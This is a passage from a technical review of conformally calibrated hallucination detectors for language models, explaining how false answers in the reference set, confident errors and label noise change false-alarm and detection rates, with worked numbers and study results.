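| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | 41% | 58% | 76% |
| GSM8K, two small models | 18% and 44% | 33% and 64% | 62% and 74% |

In the first three rows, the combination had the highest detection rate in all twelve pairings, though its lead over the best single score ranged from almost nothing to 5.6 points. More usefully, it doesn't require knowing in advance which score is best. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, the score based on word overlap between samples detected none of the prompts that led to hallucinations, while the combination detected 87%.

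The last two rows show what happens when many of the scores are poor. Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model, writes long answers that usually differ somewhat in meaning, so grouping them by meaning reveals little. One version of semantic entropy had an AUROC of 34% there, which is worse than guessing. On GSM8K, the word-overlap score was the best of the seven, although it had detected nothing on mathematics under the stricter two-failure allowance described earlier. Poor scores add noise and tighten the limits for the good ones. With alpha = 10% and ε = 0.2, going from four scores to seven lowers the smallest limit from 1% to 0.46%.

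These detection rates do not test the guarantee. Li and colleagues define detection power at the point where the measured false-alarm rate equals 10%, but an operator would have to use the limits from the formula. Because those limits are conservative, the operator would probably see a false-alarm rate below 10% and fewer detections than the table shows.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani and colleagues use the reference set to build the score itself, which they call the Calibrated Entropy Score. It needs only one pass of the model, compared with 20 samples per question for Li and colleagues. They pool the token entropies of all the reference answers into one distribution, F0, where F0(z) is the share of reference tokens with entropy at most z. A long answer contributes more tokens and so has more influence on F0 than a short one. The score of a new answer is

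√(F0(mean entropy) × F0(maximum entropy)).

The earlier four-token answer has a mean entropy of about 0.43 and a maximum of 1.4. If 70% of reference tokens have entropy at most 0.43 and 96% have entropy at most 1.4, the answer's score is √(0.70 × 0.96), or about 0.82.

The score lies between 0 and 1 but is not a p-value, so flagging answers that score above 0.95 would not give a 5% false-alarm rate. F0 describes single tokens, but the maximum is taken over a whole answer, and a longer answer has more chances of containing an extreme token. If token entropies are independent, a correct answer of five tokens has a 23% chance that its maximum lies in the top 5% of F0, and one of twenty tokens has a 64% chance. This makes it doubtful that one threshold can serve tasks with very different answer lengths, as Villani and colleagues suggest. A company could get a proper threshold by building F0 from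 one batch of reference answers, scoring a second batch, and applying the conformal rule to those scores.

The theory behind the score assumes that the token entropies of a correct answer, given its length, are independent draws from F0. If that holds, the reference set can be small. Villani and colleagues derive a bound that requires 738 correct one-token answers, but only 37 correct twenty-token answers, to estimate F0 to within five percentage points everywhere with 95% confidence.

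The assumption concerns only the entropies of the words in a sentence, not the words themselves, which are not independent. Villani and colleagues checked the correlation between each token's entropy and the next one's within the same answer. The median was 0.061, and about 80% of the answers were consistent with no correlation, although 16% had correlations above 0.3 or below −0.3. This supports part of the assumption, but it does not show that different correct answers share one distribution. An answer to a difficult question could have high entropies throughout and still show no correlation from one token to the next. If answers differ in this way, 37 answers of twenty tokens carry much less information than 740 independent tokens would.

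Villani and colleagues also prove that the false-alarm rate falls exponentially as answers get longer, but the bound is loose for answers of ordinary length. The bound depends on the largest possible entropy, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a threshold that corresponds to a mean entropy one nat above normal, the bound is 49% for a 50-token answer and reaches 5% only at about 207 tokens. Their proof that the detection rate approaches 100% at the same time also requires that false answers can contain token entropies higher than any in a correct answer. This condition seems unlikely to hold, since a correct answer can also contain a word that the model was very unsure about.

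In the experiments, the score did about as well as simpler ones. Its median AUROC over the 80 pairings of a model with a question set was 0.653, while plain mean entropy and perplexity, a measure based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, both reached 0.652. The length of the answer alone gave 0.562. Methods that need several samples were not clearly better: three variants of kernel language entropy, a relative of semantic entropy, had medians between 0.647 and 0.651. By average rank, the Calibrated Entropy Score came third of 17 methods, so it is a reasonable choice where computation is expensive. (The ranking is for the version that uses all outputs as references. The next section deals with its tolerance of false ones.)

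The gain over mean entropy is tiny because F0 never decreases. Applying it to the mean entropy can create ties but otherwise leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so it hardly affects the AUROC. The reference distribution can improve the ranking only through how it balances the mean against the maximum.

Villani and colleagues used the same answers to build F0 and to measure the AUROC. This probably inflates the AUROC very little, because F0 has little effect on the ranking. Reusing answers would matter much more in a test of the threshold. If a company sets its threshold so that 10% of its reference answers exceed it, and then measures false alarms on those same answers, it will find a rate of 10% whether or not the threshold works on new answers.

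### Calibrating on false outputs instead

All these methods control false alarms and leave the detection rate to chance. Sinha's approach of calibrating on false outputs does the reverse. The procedure sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold near the bottom, so that only a share alpha of false outputs falls below it. With 99 false outputs and a 5% limit on misses, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. A new false output, if exchangeable with the others, then has a 95% chance of a flag. (Sinha rounds (n + 1) × alpha up when choosing the rank, whereas a strict guarantee requires rounding down. With 600 false outputs, the difference is less than 0.2 percentage points.)

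In the running example, catching 95% of false outputs requires a threshold of 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, and 36.1% of correct outputs score above that. Among the company's 10,000 answers, 27% of which are false, the detector would miss 135 false answers, but staff would have to read about 2,640 correct ones. A hospital might accept that much extra reading to miss so few false answers, but a shop probably would not.

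Sinha's score is the average of three measures. They compare the meaning of the whole answer with the retrieved documents, check whether the documents entail each sentence, and count the words with no close match. With the target set at 95% detection, the results were:

| False outputs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions (Natural Questions) | 95.8% | 0% |
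| GPT-3 biographies (WikiBio) | 96.5% | 50% |
| Outputs of several models (RAGTruth) | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| ChatGPT answers (HaluEval) | 94.5% | 100% |

The detection rate was close to its target in every row, as the theory predicts, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 100%. On the ChatGPT answers, flagging 94.5% of outputs at random would have done slightly better. The two middle false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from few correct outputs. RAGTruth had 65, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 95%, and WikiBio had only about 19.

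Lowering the target did not help much. When Sinha aimed to catch only 80% of the ChatGPT errors, the detector still flagged 90% of the correct answers. At the 95% target, each of the three measures used alone flagged at least 98% of the correct answers. A detector that combined two entailment models flagged 57%, which is still high but shows that the choice of score matters.

Calibrating on false outputs also requires people to find them and label them accurately. A correct answer mislabeled as false would usually have a low score, which would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

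A company with outputs verified as correct and outputs verified as false could check whether one threshold meets both targets. In the running example none does, because keeping false alarms to 5% requires a threshold of at least 1.645, while detecting 95% of false outputs requires one of at most 0.355. For one threshold to meet both targets, the mean score of false outputs would have to be at least 3.29 instead of 2.

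## What errors in the reference set do to the detector

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers in the company's reference set are false, so the contamination rate e is 10%. For a 5% target, the company sets the threshold so that 50 reference scores lie above it, assuming that all 50 belong to correct answers. But false answers usually score high, so including them raises the threshold. If 40 of the 50 are false, only 10 of the 900 correct answers lie above the threshold. The real false-alarm rate is then about 1.1%, well below the 5% the company was willing to accept, and the detector misses false answers that a lower threshold would have caught.

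### An identity and two limits

The same count works for any contamination rate. Correct outputs make up a share 1 − e of the reference set, and a share F of them lies above the threshold. False outputs make up the remaining share e, and a share D of them lies above it. Calibration fixes the total at alpha, so

(1 − e) × F + e × D = alpha.

This derivation ignores sampling error, so it applies to large reference sets. It also assumes that correct outputs score the same way in the set as in use, and that false outputs do too. A filter can break the assumption about false outputs. For example, the agreement rule admits mainly repeated errors, which have low scores, while the errors in use also include ones that vary from sample to sample. D in the identity then describes only the errors that passed the filter.

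Solving for F gives

F = alpha − (e / (1 − e)) × (D − alpha).

The false-alarm rate falls below its target if more than a fraction alpha of the false outputs score above the threshold, and rises above it if fewer do. If the detector cannot distinguish false outputs from correct ones, F and D both equal alpha and the contamination has no effect.

Since neither F nor D can be negative, D is at most alpha / e and F is at most alpha / (1 − e).

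With 27% contamination and a 5% target, D can be at most 18.5% for any detector calibrated this way, however good its score. Suppose the company puts all 10,000 answers into the reference set, and 2,700 of them are false. A 5% target means the detector flags 500 answers. Even if all 500 were false, it would catch only 500 of the 2,700 false answers, or 18.5%. This limit is derived from the identity, not measured in an experiment, and it depends on the same assumptions.

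The limit on D matters only when e is larger than alpha. At 4% contamination and a 5% target, the limit, alpha / e, is 125%, so it has no effect. With the same target and 78% contamination, the highest hallucination rate that Villani and colleagues found, the limit is 6.4%. A looser target raises the limit, but it can still be lower than the detection rate the detector would reach with a clean reference set. Semantic entropy caught 57% of the hallucinating CoQA prompts at a 10% false-alarm rate, but it could catch at most 37% if the company set the same 10% target on a reference set that was 27% false.

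Errors in the reference set reduce the detection rate more for better detectors. A perfect score ranks every false output above every correct one, so with a clean reference set and a 5% target, it catches every false output. If 10% of the reference set is false, the top 5% of the reference scores all belong to false outputs. The threshold then sits at the median of the false outputs' scores, and the detector misses half of them. Its AUROC is 1 in both cases. A company that buys a better score without cleaning its reference set may see little improvement.

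The limit on F needs fewer assumptions, because it holds whatever the false outputs look like. With a 5% target, F is at most 5.6% at 10% contamination and at most 6.8% at 27%. A company that cares mostly about false alarms can set the target to (1 − e) × alpha instead of alpha, which keeps F at or below alpha but lowers the detection rate.

### The running example with errors

In the running example, correct scores have mean 0, false scores have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a clean reference set, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm target was 1.645, and the detector caught 63.9% of false outputs. When 10% of the reference set is false (e = 10%), the threshold must satisfy 0.9 × F + 0.1 × D = 5%, which gives about 2.27. False alarms fall to about 1.2% and detection to about 39.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other contamination rates.

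| Contamination rate | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Limit on detection (alpha / e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.645 | 5.0% | 63.9% | none |
| 1% | 1.70 | 4.4% | 61.7% | none |
| 4% | 1.89 | 2.9% | 54.4% | none |
| 10% | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 27% | 2.91 | 0.2% | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| 78% | 3.52 | 0.02% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Up to 10% contamination, each percentage point lowers detection by about 2.4 points on average. Beyond that, each point lowers it by less, because there is less left to lose. By 27%, the detector is already close to the limit, and almost everything above the threshold is false.

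Suppose 27% of the company's 10,000 answers are false. With a clean reference set, the detector correctly flags about 1,725 false answers and raises 365 false alarms. With 10% contamination, it correctly flags about 1,065 and raises about 85 false alarms. Staff might well prefer the contaminated version, since 93% of the flags they read are right instead of 83%, but they would not see the roughly 660 additional false answers that reached customers. The reference scores would not reveal the problem either, because 5% of them lie above the threshold at any contamination rate.

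The company could try to compensate by raising its target. Since 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 63.9% = 10.9%, a nominal target of 10.9% would put the threshold back at 1.645. But this requires knowing both e and D. If the company assumed 10% contamination but its set was clean, its false-alarm rate would be 10.9%, more than twice what it wanted.

Contamination reduces detection more at strict targets, because fewer reference scores lie above the threshold and most of those can come from false outputs. With e = 10%, detection falls from 37% to under 10% at a 1% target, but only from 88% to 81% at a 20% target.

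### A bound for reference sets of any size

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a related result that does not need a large reference set. Their Lemma 2.2 concerns a set with n₀ correct and n₁ false members. In the terms used here, the probability that a conformal p-value flags a new correct output is at most

alpha − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − alpha − E[F̂₁(Q̂)]).

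Q̂ is the threshold, F̂₁(Q̂) is the share of false references that score at or below it, and E is the average over possible draws of the reference set. So 1 − E[F̂₁(Q̂)] is the average share of false references above the threshold, and the bracket is that share minus alpha. If there are 900 correct and 100 false references, 39.5% of the false ones score above the threshold, and the target alpha is 5%, then the bound is 5% − (100 / 901) × 34.5%, or about 1.2%. This agrees with the identity because n₁ / (n₀ + 1) is nearly e / (1 − e) in a large set.

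They also prove a version for a set in which each member is false with probability e. In the notation of the identity, this is F ≤ alpha − e × (D − F), which rearranges to (1 − e) × F + e × D ≤ alpha. It is an inequality because conformal p-values are slightly conservative in small sets.

The lemma guarantees that false alarms stay at or below their target only if E[F̂₁(Q̂)] is less than 1 − alpha, which means that, on average, a fraction greater than alpha of the false references must score above the threshold. Bashari and colleagues expect this when the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody has designed the false references to evade it.

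The condition depends on the top of the score range, so a good AUROC does not guarantee it. Suppose false outputs in the running example had a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.3. The AUROC would be 0.68, higher than many that Villani and colleagues measured for real detectors. Yet almost no false output would score above 1.6, and contamination would slightly raise the false-alarm rate instead of lowering it.

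### Experiments with images

Bashari and colleagues tested the effect on six image datasets. The normal images always came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and the outliers from other collections, such as handwritten digits, house numbers or textures. The detector used features from a pre-trained image network. The researchers mixed outliers into the reference set at a known rate, measured the false-alarm rate on fresh normal images, and repeated this for 100 random splits of the data. They also calibrated the same detector on a reference set without outliers, which an operator could not do in practice.

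| Outliers in the reference set | False alarms, 1% target | Detection with a clean set, 1% target | False alarms, 3% target | Detection with a clean set, 3% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.17 times | 2.7% | 1.06 times |
| 3% | 0.5% | 1.55 times | 1.9% | 1.24 times |
| 5% | 0.4% | 1.96 times | 1.5% | 1.45 times |

The false-alarm rates are for the contaminated set, and the detection figures compare the clean set with the contaminated one. At a 1% target, 5% contamination cut the false-alarm rate to less than half the target and roughly halved detection. The loss was smaller at the 3% target, as the running example would suggest.

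The identity can be used to estimate the detection rates behind these ratios. If F is 0.4% with 5% contamination and a 1% target, D must be about 12%, so a detector calibrated on the clean set would have caught about a quarter of the outliers. The estimate is crude because the published rates are rounded averages over six datasets.

Three tabular datasets gave similar results. On one of them, shuttle, false alarms kept falling below a 2% target as the contamination rate rose.

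These experiments used images and tables of measurements rather than language model outputs, and the difference probably matters. Almost any detector would score a handwritten digit among photographs as unusual, but a false answer to a customer's question usually looks much like a correct one, and some false answers look more certain than correct ones. The contamination rates were also low. An unfiltered set of chatbot answers could easily have five times the highest error rate in the table. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect but give little evidence of its size for a hallucination detector.

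### Confident errors

The chatbot's wrong refund period is the opposite kind of error, because it gets a low score on any measure of variation. Suppose the false 10% of the reference set has a mean score of −1 instead of 2, and the false outputs in use score the same way. The threshold then drops only slightly, from 1.645 to about 1.60. False alarms rise to about 5.5%, close to the limit of 5.6%, and the detector catches under 1% of these errors.

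Here the contamination does little harm to the threshold. Cleaning the set would not help catch the errors, since a clean threshold of 1.645 would also catch under 1% of them. The company would need a different score, perhaps one that compares each answer with its policy page.

A real reference set probably contains both kinds of error. Suppose that 5% of it consists of uncertain errors, with mean score 2, and another 5% of confident errors, with mean score −1. Only the uncertain errors raise the threshold, which is then about 1.94, and the false-alarm rate is 2.6%. The detector catches 52% of the uncertain errors and almost none of the confident ones, or 26% overall. Most of the misses are confident errors, so a clean reference set would raise the overall rate only to 32%.

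This also limits what the company can learn from its false-alarm rate. If it checks some flagged and unflagged answers and finds that the detector flags close to 5% of the correct ones, it still can't tell whether the reference set is nearly clean or has many errors that score low.

### How common confident errors are

Estimates of how many hallucinations are confident depend on how researchers define confidence. A strict definition requires a model to repeat itself word for word. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten were identical. Semantic entropy is zero for these errors and for any that the model rewords without changing the meaning, so it probably misses a larger share entirely.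 They then fine-tuned models to vary their answers more, which increased disagreement mainly where the model was wrong. On SQuAD, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for the same model from 0.705 to as much as 0.759. A company that fine-tuned its model this way would have to recalibrate its detector, because the scores of correct answers would change too.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it knows the answer. They picked questions that the model answered correctly every time in a plain format. Then they asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child who needs help with a school project, and kept the cases the model now got wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and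 by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from an equal number of correct ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the cut-off. These errors seem to be systematic. For a Llama model on TriviaQA, 27% of the high-certainty errors found in either of two settings occurred in both, compared with less than 4% for random selections of errors. High certainty was also more common in models trained to follow instructions. About 20% of the Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

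These percentages leave out the refund case, because Simhi and colleagues excluded questions to which a model consistently believes a wrong answer. They did this to isolate errors that ignorance could not explain. They also chose their cut-off to balance two kinds of mistake, not to hit a fixed false-alarm rate. With a 5% false-alarm target, the share of errors that pass unflagged could be quite different.

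Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors directly, including misconceptions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the model's most likely answer all had the same wrong meaning. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied across samples, using four models and two question sets.

| Detector | AUROC on errors that vary | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
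|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Trained classifier on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

In most of the tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC below 0.5 on self-consistent errors, so these errors tended to score lower than correct answers. The condition of Lemma 2.2 is likely to fail in this situation. The trained classifier performed much better, but it needs labelled examples of errors.

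Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. They compared models from 1 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, so the trend may not extend to the newest models. If it does, a company that moves to a larger model will probably have fewer errors in its reference set, and those that remain will do less damage to the threshold but be harder to find in use.

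A second model may help find self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a classifier on a second model's internal state raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test, for instance from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama3.1-8B on science questions. The low overlap is also encouraging for a company that selects its reference set by agreement between models, although models trained on more similar data could share more errors.

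Some published detection rates may look better than they should because the test sets count admissions of uncertainty as hallucinations. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged responses such as "I am not sure but maybe ..." more often than confident wrong answers. In an audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title, the same team found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. (They use "confabulation" for a confident error that no rewording of the question corrects. This is close to the opposite of the arbitrary errors that Farquhar and colleagues gave that name.)

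Their finding also matters for reference sets. A grader may reasonably pass an answer in which the chatbot admits that it doesn't know something, since the answer contains no false statement. But if such answers score higher than hallucinations, they raise the threshold just as false answers do. The company may want to leave them out and handle them separately, because it can recognise most of them from their wording without a detector.

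None of these studies gives a single rate that an operator could use. The 12% figure and the 10% to 40% range come from different definitions, models and prompts, and both cover only models of 27 billion parameters or fewer. The studies still suggest that confident errors are common enough to matter, and that lowering the threshold would not catch most of them at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

### Is the Calibrated Entropy Score robust?

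Villani and colleagues' Calibrated Entropy Score uses the reference distribution F0 to convert an answer's mean and maximum token entropy into a score. They say it is remarkably robust to contamination. In one test, they replaced up to half of the reference tokens with tokens from hallucinated answers. The median AUROC over 80 pairings of a model with a question set was 0.6531 with a clean reference and 0.6533 with half of the tokens replaced. In another, they flipped randomly chosen labels from the judge before building the reference distribution, and repeated this 30 times for each share of labels flipped. With half of the labels flipped, the median AUROC was 0.6530. They conclude that operators can use noisy labels "without any performance penalty".

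The tests support this conclusion for ranking, but they were almost certain to do so. The comparison with plain mean entropy showed that F0 can affect the ranking only through how it balances the mean against the maximum, and contamination barely changes F0. The median gap between correct and hallucinated tokens is 0.10, so replacing half of the reference tokens typically shifts F0 by no more than 0.05 at any point.

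A threshold does not have this protection. In the running example, the AUROC is 0.92 in every row of the table, but detection falls from 63.9% to 6.4%. The effect is smaller for a weak score but does not disappear. If the scores of correct and false outputs are normal with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.653 corresponds to means 0.56 standard deviations apart. At a target false-alarm rate of 5%, a clean reference set gives a detection rate of about 14%. With 50% contamination, the false-alarm rate falls to about 2.4% and detection to about 8%, while the AUROC remains 0.653. These figures come from the normal model, not from the data of Villani and colleagues, who could have measured the effect by setting a threshold on each contaminated set and counting the flagged outputs.

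The label-noise test is also milder than its error rates suggest. Suppose 27% of answers are false and a judge mislabels 10% of answers at random. The judge then passes true answers making up 65.7% of the total and false answers making up 2.7%, so 3.9% of the reference set is false. At a 20% error rate, 8.5% of the set is false. At 50%, the judge is choosing at random, and 27% of the set is false, the same as without filtering.

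Villani and colleagues note that judge models are typically 80% to 90% accurate. In the running example, random judging errors in 10% to 20% of cases would reduce detection from 63.9% to between 43% and 55%. Real judges are more likely to pass plausible errors, including some that they share with the model, so assuming random errors is optimistic in that respect. The assumption may also be pessimistic, because plausible errors could have lower scores and so affect the threshold less.

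The theoretical guarantee is the limit given earlier for unfiltered sets, ε + γ, where ε is the sampling error and γ is at most the contaminated share of tokens. It does not settle the matter either, though it is useful in the middle of the distribution. If γ is 4%, an entropy that appears to be at the median is actually between the 46th and 54th percentiles, apart from sampling error.

The same margin is large relative to a 5% tail. If 5% of a contaminated distribution lies above some value, the share of the clean distribution above it can be anywhere from 1% to 9% when γ is 4%, and from 0% to 32% when γ is 27%. The identity gives a much tighter upper limit because it uses the fact that the contaminated set is a mixture that still contains all the correct outputs. With 27% contamination, the clean share above the value can't exceed 6.8%. Neither result prevents that share from falling to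 nearly zero, in which case the detector would raise hardly any false alarms but miss most of the false outputs.

Villani and colleagues also bound the error in the score itself. If the reference distribution is off by at most d, the Calibrated Entropy Score, which runs from 0 to 1, is off by at most √(2d). This bound is 0.28 for d = 0.04 and 0.73 for d = 0.27. They prove a sharper bound of 2d / η when both of the distribution values in the formula are at least η and d is no larger than η. Near the top of the scale, where η might be 0.8, contamination that shifts the distribution by 0.027 moves the score by less than 0.07, which could still move an answer across a threshold of 0.95.

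## Removing errors from the reference set

If the company suspects that 10% of its 1,000 reference answers are false, the obvious fix is to drop the 100 with the highest scores and set the threshold on the other 900. This is appealing because nobody has to read the answers.

In the running example, the 100 highest scores belong to about 61 false answers and 39 correct ones. Deleting all 100 removes most of the false answers, but it also removes the correct answers that show how high a correct answer can score. The threshold falls to about 1.40, below the 1.645 that a clean set would give. The false-alarm rate rises from 1.2%, which is below the 5% target, to about 8%.

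Counting gives the size of the overshoot. If the company deletes a share e from the top and lets a share alpha of the rest lie above the threshold, then

F = alpha + (e / (1 − e)) × (1 − D).

The false-alarm rate therefore exceeds its target for any detector that misses some false outputs. In the running example, it is about 12% at 27% contamination. The rate is highest when the score cannot tell false outputs from correct ones. The uncleaned set would then have met the 5% target exactly, but deleting the top 10% raises the rate to 14.5%.

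### Checking before deleting

Bashari and colleagues propose a method called Label-Trim, which spends a small amount of human effort on the same high-scoring outputs:

1. Sort the reference outputs by score.
2. Have a person check the m highest.
3. Remove the ones that the person finds false, and keep the others.
4. Recompute the conformal p-values with the outputs that remain.

With 1,000 reference answers, 10% of them false, the company might check the 50 with the highest scores. In the running example, about 39 of those are false. Removing them leaves 961 answers, and a 5% target puts the threshold at the 48th-highest remaining score, or about 1.83. False alarms rise from 1.2% to 3.4%. Detection rises from 39.5% to 57%, compared with 63.9% for a clean set. Checking 50 answers therefore recovers nearly three-quarters of the lost detection, although about 60 false answers remain. To do this,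 the company doesn't need to know the contamination rate or how false answers score.

The theorem behind the method requires m to be at most alpha × (n + 1), which is 50 here. This limit restricts the checks to outputs at or above the threshold computed before cleaning. When m is within the limit, the theorem bounds the probability that the detector flags a new correct output. Like other conformal guarantees, the bound holds on average over possible reference sets, and it does not guarantee a minimum detection rate.

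As before, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% only if at least 5% of the false outputs left in the set score above the new threshold. In the example, about 29% do. If none did, the rate would be 5% × 961 / 900, or 5.3%, so it can exceed 5% only slightly when few errors remain.

Label-Trim also relies on the verdicts of the person checking the answers. If that person wrongly passes one in five of the false answers, the company removes about 32 of them instead of 39, and detection reaches 54% instead of 57%. Wrongly rejecting correct answers is more dangerous, because a checker who rejected everything would remove every answer checked, whether or not it was correct. A company that used a judge model for the checks would need to know how often the model rejects correct answers with unusual wording, since such answers may be common near the top of the list.

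### Results on images

In the image experiments described earlier, Bashari and colleagues used 3,000 reference images and allowed 50 checks. With 5% contamination and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, blind trimming raised the actual rate from 0.4% to 3.6%, while Label-Trim gave 0.8%. Label-Trim detected 1.79 times as many outliers as the uncleaned set did, compared with 1.96 times for a clean set, so it recovered about four-fifths of the detections lost to contamination. It did this even though it could remove at most 50 of the roughly 150 outliers in the reference set.

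The theorem does not cover this result because the experiment used 50 checks, and the theorem's limit is 30 for 3,000 references and a 1% target. The measured false-alarm rate was still within the target, which is encouraging but is evidence only about these image datasets.

The researchers also tried using the same 50 checks on a random sample of the reference set and calibrating only on the verified images. This detected nothing at the 1% target, because 50 references cannot give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%.

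### A budget for 10,000 answers

Which answers the company should check depends on the target and on how many answers are false. The table uses the running example with a reference set of 10,000 answers. "Top checked" means Label-Trim with the largest number of checks the theorem allows. "Random sample" means the company checks the same number of answers at random and calibrates only on those it finds correct. All detection rates are calculated from the normal model.

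| False answers | Target | Checks | Detection, uncleaned | Detection, top checked | Detection, random sample | Detection, clean set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 100 | 20% | 30% | usually 0% | 37% |
| 4% | 5% | 500 | 54% | 63% | 63% | 64% |
| 10% | 5% | 500 | 39% | 57% | 63% | 64% |
| 27% | 5% | 500 | 18% | 34% | 63% | 64% |

Label-Trim is clearly better in the first row, where 100 random checks usually yield fewer than the 99 correct answers that a 1% target requires. At 27% contamination, the random sample is far better. Although nearly all of the 500 highest-scoring answers are false, removing them still leaves a set that is 23% false. The random sample yields about 365 verified answers with no errors, but its false-alarm rate varies more, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point across samples.

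A sensible first step is therefore to check 100 answers chosen at random. If about 27 are false, the company should keep checking at random and discard the unverified answers. If only a few are false and the target is strict, it should check the answers with the highest scores next.

Suppose the company estimates 10% contamination and checks the top 500 answers, which takes about 42 hours. It removes about 395 false answers and keeps 105 correct ones. The remaining 9,605 answers include about 605 false ones, or 6.3%. The threshold is now lower, so about 375 unchecked answers are above it, roughly 175 of them false. Checking those as well would raise detection to about 62.5% and false alarms to 4.6%.

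That second batch already exceeds the theorem's limit. If the company carried on until it had checked every answer above the threshold, it would need about 1,110 checks in total and its false-alarm rate would be 5.2%. The false answers still in the set would all score below the threshold. They would make the set larger, and so raise the number of answers allowed above the threshold, without being among them.

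### Confident errors and the random audit

Checking the highest-scoring answers misses errors that score low. Suppose the false 10% of the 10,000 answers are confident errors with a mean score of −1. The company checks the top 500 answers and finds about five false ones. It might conclude that about 1% of its reference set is false, when nearly 1,000 false answers remain.

A random audit would correct that impression. About ten of 100 answers drawn from the whole set would be false, which would put the contamination rate between roughly 5% and 18%. If the audit found no errors, the company could be fairly sure the rate was below 3%. These estimates hold however the detector scores the errors, provided the checker can recognise them.

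When both kinds of error are present, the two checks serve different purposes. In the earlier mix of 5% uncertain and 5% confident errors, checking the top 500 of 10,000 answers removes about 260 uncertain errors and brings the false-alarm rate to 4.8%, so the threshold is nearly right. About 740 false answers remain, two-thirds of them confident. An audit that finds several copies of the same wrong refund period shows that the company needs to correct its source documents or change its score.

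The same exception appears in particle physics, where researchers calibrate anomaly detectors on collisions they presume to be ordinary background. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) adds a second exception, for stray signals that are also in the score's training data. It suggests active cleaning to recover detection when there is a budget for labels.

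### Correcting for errors without removing them

Another approach leaves the errors in place and adjusts the threshold for their expected effect. Two studies do this for classifiers that return a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Errors in the calibration labels usually make these sets larger than necessary.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, assume that a known share ε of labels has been replaced by labels drawn at random from all the classes. For any threshold q, let Fⁿ(q) be the share of noisy labels that fall inside the prediction set and Fʳ(q) the share of random labels that do. The share of true labels inside it is then

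Fᶜ(q) = (Fⁿ(q) − ε × Fʳ(q)) / (1 − ε).

They search for the q at which this equals the promised rate. Both quantities on the right are easy to estimate, because a classifier can score any label, including a random wrong one, for any image.

For a hallucination detector, the matching formula is the identity from the previous section, solved for F. But it contains D, and the company has no way to generate the chatbot's natural errors at random. Swapping answers between questions would produce false outputs, but Sinha's results showed that such outputs bear little resemblance to real errors.

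*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) uses a more general model, which suggests a way around this. The method needs a matrix of the probabilities of each true label given each observed label. It also assumes that the observed label depends on the input only through the true label.

With two labels, the calculation is short. Suppose a judge model passes some of the company's answers and rejects the rest, and that 10% of the passed answers and 60% of the rejected ones are false. At some threshold, 10.9% of the passed answers and 40.3% of the rejected ones score higher. Then

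0.9 × F + 0.1 × D = 10.9%
0.4 × F + 0.6 × D = 40.3%

and the solution is F = 5% and D = 64%. The company has found the clean threshold without identifying a single false answer.

The correction requires knowing the 10% and the 60%, and small mistakes in them matter. If we assumed that 12% of the passed answers were false, the correction would give a threshold of about 1.51 and a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Checking 400 of the passed answers would estimate the 10% only to within about three percentage points, but it would also yield about 360 verified correct answers, which are enough to set a 5% threshold directly. The correction is more useful when the error rates come from another source, such as when an organisation deliberately randomises labels to protect privacy, a case that both papers mention.

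The independence assumption is also doubtful for a judge model. It holds only if the judge is as likely to pass a plausible false answer as an absurd one. The false answers that a judge passes probably score lower than those it rejects, so D would differ between the two equations.

Sesia and colleagues relax part of this by allowing a confidence range for the matrix's inverse instead of exact values, which makes the threshold more cautious. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with imperfect human labels, their methods gave smaller prediction sets than standard calibration and maintained the target 90% coverage.

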